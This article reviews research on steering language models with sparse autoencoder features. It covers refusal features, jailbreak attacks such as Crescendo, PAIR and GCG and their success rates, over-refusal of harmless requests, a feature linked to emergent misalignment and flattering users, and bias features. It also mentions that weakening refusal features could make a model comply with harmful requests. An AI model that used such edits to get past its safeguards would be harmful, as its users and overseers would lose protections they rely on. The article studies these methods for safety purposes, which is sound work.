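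*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives broader support from four models and ten simple tasks, such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. Among features whose removal had some effect, gradients predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, while a linear fit to activations did so in only 17–35%. The linear fit scored below 50% because it used only the last token, where many of the features never fired, and a prediction of no effect counted as wrong.

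Gradients are less reliable for large edits. When the researchers steered at a feature's observed maximum, the gradient still almost always predicted the direction of the effect correctly. At five times the maximum, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Since researchers often steer at several times the maximum, attribution is better for shortlisting features than for predicting how much the behavior will change.

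Attribution can also miss a feature that would steer well but was not unusually active on the prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say the gradient alone is better for finding features that could push a model toward a given response, while attribution is better for finding the features that produced it. This makes attribution a more natural choice for suppressing a behavior than for inducing one.

### The "provocative" feature

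The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both of OpenAI's experiments. Of the selected features, it was also the strongest at inducing each behavior, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't say whether these are percentage points, but the 53% almost certainly is, because the model showed no misaligned behavior before steering and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The 40% presumably is too.

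The feature's direction promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt". It activates most strongly on passages that GPT-5 described as long political arguments and emotionally charged public commentary. Steering with it produced text that GPT-5 called provocative, aggressive and incendiary, often with violent or extreme rhetoric. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

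None of this is specific to misalignment or to flattering users. One plausible explanation is that the feature makes responses more extreme in general. A grader might then count a violent rant as misaligned and an exaggerated endorsement of the user's opinion as undesirable validation. Choosing features by their causal effect on a grade selects any feature that changes the grade, and the one with the largest effect may have a much broader meaning than the behavior the researchers wanted to control.

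A developer who turned this feature down to stop a model from flattering users might also weaken its political speeches and its angry fictional characters. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report no tests of such side effects. Still, someone searching the labels for "flattery" or "misalignment" would probably not have found this feature or noticed that the two behaviors have something in common.

### Trial steering

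The most direct test is to steer with a feature and grade what the model writes. This requires generating and grading many responses per feature, so researchers test only a shortlist. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tried 1,000 candidates found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. *CorrSteer* (2025) shortlists features whose activations during generation correlate with task success. It sets each feature's steering strength to its average activation on correct answers and discards features that don't improve results when steered.

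Testing features at a single steering strength can reject some that would work at a higher one. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, ranked features by how much more they fired on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and kept those that also shifted the model's output. They steered with each feature by adding up to 20 times its decoder direction, and looked for the smallest multiple that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features reached this threshold. A multiple of 2 was enough for 23 of them, while 39 needed 3 and 25 needed 5, so testing only at 2 would have missed 65 of the 88. Khan and colleagues did not compare these features with random directions, so some of the extra refusals may have come simply from disturbing the model.

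Features with many close neighbors in the SAE's dictionary tended to need less steering strength, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with such a feature also pushes its neighbors, which helps if they promote the same behavior. If they don't, it could cause side effects, which the study did not measure.

A successful trial may also not carry over to other prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary with the input and the wording of the prompt, and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Picking the best of many candidates also favors features that happened to do well on the trial prompts, so a fair estimate of a feature's effect requires new prompts.

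Duan screens features for consistency and side effects before steering, using properties such as how often a feature activates and how close its direction is to those of other features. The screening helped find features that had more consistent effects in new contexts and disturbed other features less. But the most useful predictor differed between models, so a rule that works for one model may need refitting for another.

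## Refusal features

O'Brien and colleagues measured how amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini affects its responses to requests it should refuse, such as how to wreck a car, and requests it should answer, such as how to kill a frozen program. They also measured the effect on the model's knowledge and reasoning. They released the study in November 2024 and revised it in 2025. Several later studies use their method or include it as a comparison.

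### One feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. The model refused, and 52 SAE features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers clamped each of these features to an absolute activation of 12 and ran the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, many posed as role-play or hypothetical exercises. Clamping feature 22373 raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from about 58% to 97%.

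Clamping lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts for 39 of the 52 features. This is a useful control because it shows that disturbing Phi-3 Mini at this strength doesn't usually make it refuse more. Feature 22373 must therefore have a more specific connection to refusal.

A feature can cause refusals by making a request look dangerous, without representing a general tendency to decline. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B on borderline requests that it normally answers. For a request about a laboratory experiment, adding an "infectious disease" feature made the model refuse, and the refusal matched that topic.

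For their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 22373 to 10 and to 12. They compared this with a system prompt (text placed before the conversation) that told the model to behave responsibly and to refuse users who keep pushing. They also tried attention steering, which increases the weight that 64 of the model's attention heads give to that prompt. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

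| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 68.00% | 83.50% |
| Attention steering | 91.60% | 56.40% | 56.30% | 69.10% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 35.56% |

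Clamping the feature to 10 raised refusals of harmful prompts by 32 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. Going from 10 to 12 was a much worse tradeoff. The model refused another 5% of the harmful prompts and another 28% of the harmless ones, and it lost 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the model at 12 had lost about three quarters of its margin over guessing.

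Clamping the feature to 10 and attention steering made the model refuse almost the same share of harmful Wild Guard prompts, so their side effects can be compared directly. Clamping caused less over-refusal, at 41% against 56%, but did not preserve capability better. The two methods scored within about two points of each other on MMLU and GSM8K, and attention steering scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, at 63.80% against 60.11%.

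The system prompt barely lowered scores on the capability tests, but it raised refusals of harmful prompts by only 11 points. It also made the model refuse more of the harmless questions in the XSTest benchmark, which contain alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process. The model refused 55.2% of these questions with the system prompt, 36.4% with the feature clamped to 10, and 21.6% when unsteered.

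O'Brien and colleagues chose feature 22373 because it had the strongest effect on harmful prompts. Another feature from the same search, 20528, distinguished better between harmful and harmless prompts. Clamping it to 12 made the model refuse 79.10% of harmful prompts and 19.47% of harmless ones, a gap of 60 points. For feature 22373, the gap was 50 points at a clamp value of 10 and only 28 at 12. Feature 20528 also left the GSM8K score at 76.88%, but MMLU still fell to 57.51%. Choosing feature 20528 would thus have avoided much of the over-refusal, but not the loss of knowledge.

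### Long conversations and automated attacks

Crescendo is an automated attack in which one language model talks to another for up to ten turns, starting with innocent questions and working toward a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues used GPT-4o as the attacker and ran about 100 conversations on each of five topics. On average, the attack succeeded in 55.92% of conversations against the unsteered model, 42.74% with the feature clamped to 10 and 32.58% with it clamped to 12. With the system prompt instead of clamping, the average was 29.36%. On these figures, the prompt's few sentences protected the model slightly better than the stronger clamp did, without the damage that clamping caused.

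However, the appendix reports a second Crescendo test with the same system prompt, in which the attack succeeded 71.2% of the time. On the malware topic alone, the success rates in the two tests are 7.82% and 100%, a difference far too large to be chance. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. Whatever the cause, we can't tell from these results whether the system prompt or the clamp works better in long conversations.

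Results from a different attack, PAIR, are better evidence that clamping helps at all. In PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. PAIR succeeded 91.44% of the time against the unsteered model, 82.04% with the clamp at 6, 41.10% at 10 and 10.01% at 12. Protection against this attack therefore required strengths that also do a lot of damage.

Weaker clamps did work against GCG, an attack that appends a computer-optimized string of tokens to the request. O'Brien and colleagues clamped features 22373 and 20528 together. With both clamped at 4, the attack's success rate fell from 53.75% to 13.00%, while MMLU fell by only three points and GSM8K rose slightly. At a clamp value of 6, the success rate was 3.25% and MMLU was down seven points. But the researchers had optimized the strings against the unsteered model. An attacker who could optimize against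 the steered model might do much better, so these figures probably overstate the protection.

### Why the benchmark losses are not refusals

The steered model lost marks on capability benchmarks by answering questions wrongly. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether it was refusing to answer and found no refusals in any of the benchmarks. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than the others, although the correct answers are spread about evenly.

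Clamping the feature to 12 also lowered accuracy on every MMLU subject, not just sensitive ones. High-school world history dropped from 81% to 27%, while college mathematics dropped only from 35% to 30%. The unsteered model was already close to guessing in college mathematics, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that mathematics is safer from steering.

To test whether refusal itself was the problem, O'Brien and colleagues steered with a feature for Western philosophy, number 216, which they found in the same Molotov cocktail refusal. The steered model brought up philosophy in answers to unrelated questions. It discussed Kant when asked about canceling a phone subscription, and it credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Its benchmark scores fell at least as much as with the refusal feature.

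When O'Brien and colleagues clamped the philosophy feature in their initial search, refusals of harmful prompts fell to 34%, so the model became less safe as well as less capable. This is good evidence against the idea that the model lost capability because it became safer. It is weaker evidence about feature steering in general, because they measured capability for only a few features, each chosen for its strong effect on the output. Most of the 52 features barely changed refusals at the same strength, and their effect on MMLU is unknown.

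O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying feature 22373 instead of clamping it, which leaves the activation unchanged wherever the feature is inactive. Multiplying by 100 barely changed the benchmark scores, but it raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 21.6% to 32.8% without increasing refusals of harmful ones. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU to 1.80%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model was no longer giving answers in the required form. The experiment also shows that the refusal feature is slightly active on ordinary exam questions, so multiplying its activation doesn't limit the edit to dangerous requests.

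### Llama 3.1 8B and the effect of strength

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with a new SAE and the same method of finding features. The table gives their results for the better of two features, number 28305, at several clamp values.

| Clamp (absolute activation) | Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | MMLU | GSM8K |
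|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81% | 3.07% | 67.95% | 78.85% |
| 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 65.56% | 81.43% |
| 2.0 | 76.53% | 8.47% | 63.38% | 76.57% |
| 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 59.09% | 60.65% |
| 3.0 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 53.13% | 7.05% |

The main text reports only the clamp at 2.5, and its table contains a misprint. The table lists 60.65% both for GSM8K and for refusals of harmless XSTest questions. The appendix lists 8.00% for the XSTest figure, which fits the values at neighboring strengths and equals the rate without steering. The misprint makes it look as if steering caused Llama to refuse most harmless XSTest questions.

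O'Brien and colleagues describe the Llama result as the same trade-off they found in Phi-3 Mini, which is fair at a steering strength of 2.5. But as strength increases, the harms grow much faster than the benefits. At 1.5, the model refused 13 percentage points more of the harmful Wild Guard prompts, while over-refusal rose four points, MMLU accuracy fell two points, and GSM8K accuracy did not fall. Raising the strength from 2.5 to 3.0 increased refusals by two points, but the model lost nearly all its ability to solve math problems. A small edit looks reasonable here, though a developer would need to confirm the strength on new prompts.

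### Reducing over-refusal

Refusal features can also be weakened. This could make a model less cautious about harmless requests, but someone with bad intentions could use it to make the model more willing to answer harmful ones. O'Brien and colleagues note that such misuse requires access to the model's weights, and that anyone with that access can already remove safeguards by fine-tuning.

Deng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, searched for features associated with refusal and compliance, treating harmful and harmless compliance separately. They report that intervening on a single feature reduced over-refusal while maintaining safety and general capability, and did so better than earlier methods that used dense directions. If this holds up, it is more encouraging than the Phi-3 Mini result. However, their abstract gives no scores or steering strength, so it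 doesn't show whether the difference comes from a better feature, a smaller edit or an easier task. Reducing over-refusal may also not require an SAE, since Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, propose to do it by removing a single vector.

In *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, Bhargav and Zhu (2025) argue that earlier work lacked a systematic way to select features and a principled evaluation of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. They select features using contrasting prompts, and vary both the feature and the steering strength. The two Phi-3 Mini features support their emphasis on selection, because one separated harmful from harmless requests much better than the other even though both came from the same refusal.

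### A random feature in Qwen3

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, from June 2026, looked for refusal features in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, again starting from one refused request. The researchers added the chosen feature's decoder direction to the activations and, for comparison, did the same with a random feature. O'Brien and colleagues did not make this comparison in their main experiments.

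Steering with the random feature nearly eliminated refusals. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate fell from 68.5% to 2.3% on harmful XSTest prompts and from 76.0% to 1.2% on a mixed set of harmful prompts. Steering with the chosen feature instead raised the rates from the same baselines to 95.0% and 93.0%. The extra refusals therefore depended on which feature was steered and were not a general effect of disturbing the model.

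But the edit to the random feature may have been large enough to break the model without making it any more willing to help. The study counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so incoherent text counted as compliance. The size of the edit also mattered for the chosen feature, with refusals of harmful prompts peaking at a coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5, on the study's own scale, and falling to almost nothing at higher values. The researchers attribute this drop to disrupting the model's internal representations too much.

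They did not test knowledge, reasoning or fluency under steering at any strength, so their results can't show whether the Qwen3 features avoid the damage found in Phi-3 Mini. The collapse at higher strengths gives some reason to doubt that they do.

The chosen features also distinguished poorly between harmful and harmless requests. On Wild Guard, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose by 14 percentage points for both harmful and harmless prompts. The larger model's rate rose by 14 points for harmful prompts and 26 for harmless ones. This met the researchers' goal of making the models refuse whether or not a request was harmful, but for a developer who wants a safer assistant, the result is mostly over-refusal.

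### Suppressing harmful continuations

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that strengthening refusal isn't enough when a model is already inclined to comply with a request. They built a set of 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as a question about money laundering presented as a request for advice on funding an independent film. Each has a harmless counterpart in a similar setting.

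Their method, released in August 2026, makes two edits:

1. It lets the unsteered model begin an answer and takes up to the first 32 tokens. It then uses attribution to find the features that most support this continuation, and sets the top 12 to zero while the model generates its real answer.
2. It strengthens two refusal features during the first eight tokens of that answer. Ding and colleagues found these features in advance by comparing refusals with neutral answers and harmful ones. The addition is 5.5 times the amount by which a feature's average activation on refusals exceeds the higher of its two other averages.

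These settings are for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the main test model. Another version, REINS-Gate, applies the edits only when the activations on the prompt resemble those on known harmful prompts. The table compares both versions with two of the baselines. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and MT-Bench grades open-ended conversation from 1 to 10.

| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Harmful answers | Coherent refusals | Unusable output | MMLU-Pro | MT-Bench |
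|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 7.25 |
| "Refusal-SAE" baseline | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 3.06 |
| CorrSteer baseline | 43.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 46.3% | 3.65 |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 3.15 |
| REINS-Gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 7.22 |

REINS produced far more coherent refusals than the other methods. Setting 14 random features to zero changed almost nothing, so the result depends on which features the method edits. Both edits contributed, since suppression alone mostly turned harmful answers into harmless answers that were not refusals, while strengthening refusal alone left many harmful answers in place. On three public collections of harmful requests, REINS reduced the rate of harmful answers from roughly half to below 7%.

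On one of those public collections, CorrSteer reduced harmful answers to 0%, but only because every response was unusable. Without the separate count of unusable output, this result would have looked like perfect safety.

Without the gate, REINS does serious damage, most of which multiple-choice scores alone would not show. MMLU-Pro fell by less than five points, which gives some support to Ding and colleagues' conclusion that REINS largely preserves general capability. But the method changed 26.4% of the model's answers on the multiple-choice panel, and the free-text results are much worse. The MT-Bench score fell by more than half, and the share of prompts on which the model followed all its formatting and content instructions fell from 42% to 21%. Refusals of the harmless counterparts rose from 3.67% to 22.33%.

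The "Refusal-SAE" baseline is cited to O'Brien and colleagues but is very different from their intervention. They amplified one feature that they had found in a refusal. The baseline takes 40 features whose activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts and clamps them all to −1.0. Some of these features may help the model recognize harm, so suppressing them could make refusal less likely. The baseline's poor result is therefore weak evidence about whether amplifying a single refusal feature would have worked.

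The choice of model also matters. Qwen3.5-4B-Base has not been trained as an assistant and refused almost none of the disguised requests. Ding and colleagues had revised their prompts until this model answered most of them harmfully. Phi-3 Mini, by contrast, had already gone through extensive safety training. On Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, REINS reduced harmful answers from 82.0% to 51.7% but raised coherent refusals only from 3.0% to 21.3%.

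### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

REINS-Gate shows how much of the damage disappears when harmless prompts are not steered. O'Brien and colleagues had found the same in an appendix experiment with Phi-3 Mini. They ran a separate classifier on every prompt and clamped feature 22373 to 12 only if the classifier labeled the prompt harmful.

| Phi-3 Mini, feature 22373 at 12 | Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | MMLU | GSM8K |
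|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never steered | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| Always steered | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 35.56% |
| Steered if the classifier fires | 85.90% | 9.10% | 66.19% | 84.69% |

Conditional steering kept nearly three quarters of the gain in refusals and avoided almost all of the side effects. The lost refusals came from harmful prompts that the classifier missed. The test also favored the classifier, which the Wild Guard team had trained for this kind of prompt. O'Brien and colleagues warn that attackers can fool such classifiers and that conditional steering probably has the same weakness.

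A further difficulty with both results is that a system that has already judged a prompt harmful could return a fixed refusal instead of steering. The gate in REINS fired on 99.3% of harmful test prompts and 4.33% of their harmless counterparts. A fixed refusal would therefore have stopped about 99% of the harmful requests, while steering produced coherent refusals for 62.7%. At most 8% of the harmless counterparts would have been refused, counting both the gate's false alarms and the unsteered model's own refusals, compared with 4.67% under REINS-Gate.

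Conditional steering is worth using only if it does something that a fixed refusal can't. It might give a more helpful explanation, or let the model answer some prompts that the classifier wrongly flags. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using it on borderline prompts, where the classifier is uncertain and an automatic refusal would be too blunt. Neither team tested that use or compared steering with a fixed refusal.

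## Social and political bias features

Bias usually appears only as a tendency across many answers, so measuring it requires a benchmark, whereas a refusal is visible in a single answer. In its 2024 evaluation of feature steering, Anthropic tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet from the 34-million-feature SAE. It steered the model with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and ran the same set of benchmarks on every steered version.

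*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists the features tested. Most concern age, gender, race, disability, discrimination, political ideology or neutrality. A few have less to do with bias, such as one for refusal and one for Asian food. The study ran every test on every feature, so it could detect a feature's effects on topics other than its own.

The researchers measured capability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They measured bias with multiple-choice opinion questions about abortion and immigration and with BBQ, a benchmark that covers nine social categories. They sampled ten answers to each question and treated the share of each answer as its probability. For a single question, this estimate can easily be off by 15 percentage points, but averaging over many questions reduces the error.

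### How a BBQ bias score works

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses short stories about two people from different groups. In one story, a girl and a boy stay behind after a math class to talk to the teacher. The model must say who is bad at math or, in another version of the question, who is good at math. It can choose the girl, the boy or some form of "unknown". Asking both questions distinguishes a model that follows the stereotype from one that tends to name the girl regardless of the question. The correct answer is "unknown" because the story doesn't say who is good or bad at math. A longer version of the story adds a sentence that does.

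Suppose that a model gives $n_b$ answers that fit the stereotype and $n_a$ answers that go against it. For the longer stories, the bias score is

$$s_{\mathrm{dis}} = 2\,\frac{n_b}{n_b + n_a} - 1 = \frac{n_b - n_a}{n_b + n_a}$$

For the ambiguous stories, Parrish and colleagues compute the same quantity and multiply it by the error rate, on the grounds that a biased answer does more harm if it comes up more often. Every answer except "unknown" is an error here, so with $N$ questions the error rate is $(n_b + n_a)/N$, and the score simplifies to

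$$s_{\mathrm{amb}} = \frac{n_b - n_a}{N}$$

Both scores run from −100% to 100%. If a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions, follows the stereotype in 15 and goes against it in 5, it scores 10%. If steering makes the model more likely to guess and the counts become 60, 30 and 10, the score doubles to 20%, even though three quarters of the guesses still follow the stereotype.

A bias score of zero doesn't show that a model is unbiased, as Parrish and colleagues warn. *KoBBQ* (2023), a Korean benchmark in the same format, notes that a model guessing at random would also have a bias score of zero, with an accuracy of one third. An edit that made a model guess at random would therefore appear to remove its bias, unless the researchers also checked its accuracy.

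### The range of tolerable strengths

MMLU accuracy was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that this held for all 29 features. Results on PubMedQA were similar. Anthropic calls this range the "sweet spot" and measured bias only within it.

The features may agree less closely than they appear to. The nine strengths tested between −20 and 20 are five apart on average, so the test could miss the difference between a feature that starts to do damage at 6 and one that starts at 9. The appendix also does not define the unit of strength, though a factor of 5 presumably means five times a feature's observed maximum.

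Both capability tests are multiple-choice, and such tests can miss damage to free text, as they did with REINS. Durmus and colleagues give one example of a longer answer. They steered with a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" while the model completed a sentence that began with someone asking a nurse a question. At a steering factor of 5, the answer was fluent and relevant. At 12, the model ignored the sentence and rambled about men going into elementary-school teaching.

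### Why "gender bias awareness" increased measured bias

Raising the steering factor for this feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, so someone who turned it up to make a model less sexist might do the opposite. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points, but they probably are, since it also describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%. The figures cover the whole range of steering factors, so the change from the unsteered model to a factor of 5 may be much smaller.

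The increase in gender bias makes sense given the texts that activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues' examples include a remark that female nurses outnumber male ones by about ten to one, and a writer's explanation for calling a dental hygienist "she". People who discuss a stereotype usually state it first, often with supporting statistics. Amplifying the feature may therefore elicit the stereotype along with the criticism.

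The nurse example fits this explanation. The unsteered model gave six completions, five with a female nurse and one with a male nurse. At a steering factor of 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and then explained that nursing has historically been female-dominated but that many nurses are men. A person might find this answer thoughtful. On BBQ, the model could not add the caveat, and only its choice of "she" over "unknown" would count.

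Anthropic offers a similar explanation, that the steered model may overemphasize gender-related bias. It also notes that a feature's label describes its topic but not the direction of its effect, so a feature about discrimination could increase or decrease discrimination.

The larger increase in age bias is harder to explain, because the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. The feature may make the model more likely to judge individuals by group averages, whatever the group. It could also just make the model choose "unknown" less often, which would raise both scores. Counting the three kinds of answer separately would help distinguish these explanations.

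### Features that reduced bias

Turning up either of two features, "multiple perspectives and balance" and "neutrality and impartiality", tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories. Raising the first from 0 to 5 reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, and accuracy on BBQ held steady across the range. Raising the second slightly reduced accuracy.

Accuracy held steady with the "multiple perspectives" feature, so the feature probably didn't work by making the model guess. Accuracy fell slightly with "neutrality". The model may have answered "unknown" even when the story gave the answer, but Anthropic doesn't say which questions the model got wrong.

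The benefit was uneven, however. The overall bias score fell by only about 3% with "multiple perspectives", so the reductions in most categories must have been much smaller than the one for age. Anthropic also chose to highlight these two features after seeing the results for all 29, so the reported effects are probably somewhat exaggerated. Chance alone is unlikely to explain consistent drops in nine categories, but a test on new questions would give a better estimate of the effect.

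A model's BBQ score can also rise because the model gets better at answering questions in general. In *CorrSteer*, steering with selected features raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B on ambiguous BBQ questions from 59.5% to as much as 66.0%. But in a separate transfer test, features selected on MMLU raised it from 59.1% to 64.0%, while features selected on the ambiguous BBQ questions themselves raised it only to 62.1%. So much of the gain may have little to do with social bias.

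### Abortion, immigration and prompting

The opinion questions showed larger effects. Raising the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and raising the "left-wing political ideologies" feature reduced it by 47. Both changes are consistent with the features' labels.

The results for immigration were less predictable. The study's immigration feature fires on the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers, but steering with it increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. Steering with the anti-abortion feature increased them by 21.6 points, although that feature doesn't appear to fire on text about immigration.

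The labels may explain part of this. The anti-abortion label describes a stance, while the immigration label describes a claim that people both make and rebut, so amplifying the immigration feature needn't push the model toward either side. That feature may also be mainly what Arad and colleagues call an input feature, which detects a topic but has little effect on the output. Anthropic suggests that the anti-abortion feature's effect may arise because the model has correlated concepts of abortion and immigration. Opposition to the two often goes together in American political writing, so amplifying the anti-abortion feature may lead the model to answer as a conservative would.

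The neutrality features also affected political answers. One of them raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic describes as neutral, though a model choosing at random between two sides would score about the same. The study also reports that the political neutrality feature raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points. A developer who turned up neutrality to avoid taking sides would have moved the model's answers to the right on both issues. That shift could remove a bias or add one, depending on what share of such answers should count as unbiased.

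Political leaning may also be spread across too many features for any one of them to control it. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) trained SAEs on a language model's activations for tweets by Democrats and Republicans. Of the ten features that contributed most to predicting the party, five matched recognizable talking points and each fired almost exclusively on one party's tweets. The other five were harder to interpret, and even all the active features together missed some of the partisan signal.

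Prompts have off-target effects too. Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts on each issue, each telling the model to hold a particular view, and measured the answers on both issues. The table compares the changes from features and prompts. For prompts, the change is the difference between the answers under a supportive prompt and those under an opposed one.

| Intervention | Change in anti-abortion answers (points) | Change in anti-immigration answers (points) |
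|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature, −5 to 5 | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing feature, −5 to 5 | −47 | −25 |
| Abortion prompts, strongly for to strongly against | +55.0 | +7.6 |
| Abortion prompts, generally for to generally against | +70.2 | +35.2 |
| Immigration prompts, strongly for to strongly against | +12.3 | +48.8 |
| Immigration prompts, generally for to cautious | +22.3 | +47.6 |

The anti-abortion feature moved answers on immigration by 0.43 points for every point it moved answers on abortion. The ratio was 0.14 for the strong abortion prompts and 0.50 for the moderate ones. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that steering and prompting had a comparable balance of intended and off-target effects. It also suggests that the link between the two issues comes from the model rather than the SAE.

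Prompting was clearly more effective for immigration. Switching between opposing prompts of a few sentences each moved the answers by nearly 50 points, while steering the feature whose label matched the topic moved them by 3.9. But prompting also had odd effects. The model gave fewer anti-abortion answers when told to oppose abortion strongly (68%) than when told to oppose it generally (83%). With only five prompts per issue, such effects of wording could easily change the comparison.

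Anthropic lists further limits. Multiple-choice questions capture only a narrow part of a model's behavior, ten samples per question leave the results noisy, and the 29 features are a tiny fraction of the millions in the SAE. The edit also applied to the user's text, so it may change how the model reads a BBQ story as well as how it answers. The researchers concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and O'Brien and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about refusal.

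### Removing gender from a classifier

Anthropic mostly studied the effects of strengthening features. Removing the features for gender or race might be a more direct way to reduce bias. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, on a classifier that uses the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses.

The text came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The classifier was trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender alone. It was then tested on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Its accuracy was 61.9% overall and 24.4% for the group on which it did worst.

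To repair the classifier, Marks and colleagues used attribution to find 67 features that contributed to its decisions. They inspected each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% when they also retrained the classifier on the same biased data. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0%.

Critics argue that this task is too easy to show that SAEs are useful. A few words, such as "she" and "Mr.", convey most of the gender information in these biographies, so removing features for individual words removes most of that information. The critics obtained 85.6% by zeroing ten features in an SAE applied to the model's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. They also tested deleting the gendered words from the training text without using an SAE.

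| Classifier | Accuracy on balanced test | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 55 features set to zero | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| 55 features set to zero, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Only ten word-level features set to zero | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| No SAE, gendered words deleted before training | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

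The result without an SAE comes from a classifier on the model's first layer. On the fourth layer, which Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%. Still, the objection seems right. Someone inspecting features might discover a problem that nobody suspected, whereas deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem. That is the best defense of the original experiment, but the experiment doesn't test this advantage, since the researchers had built the gender bias into the data.

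Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned the procedure into an automated score for comparing SAEs. A language model replaces the human judge, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves. The 55 features above would score about 0.86. They also added a dataset of Amazon reviews, where the product category can serve as a proxy for the rating. They recommend using the score only as one part of a wider evaluation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the biographies task, to test a faster method of finding features.

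### Race in clinical text

Removing a feature is harder when the unwanted information isn't confined to a few words. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied this in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a patient was Black or white from the SAE features that hospital discharge summaries activated, though only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

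In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African American ethnicity. It fired on the words "Black" and "African-American" and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also fired on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with a similar pattern in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

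The public labels come from general text, so they would not have revealed these associations. One feature labeled as vehicle maintenance fired on heart valve replacements in the hospital records. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new descriptions from clinical examples.

Researchers tested whether the associations affect what the models write by steering with the feature on 500 accounts of hospital stays. They prompted the models to state the patient's race, then say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and then give their reasoning. Steering increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

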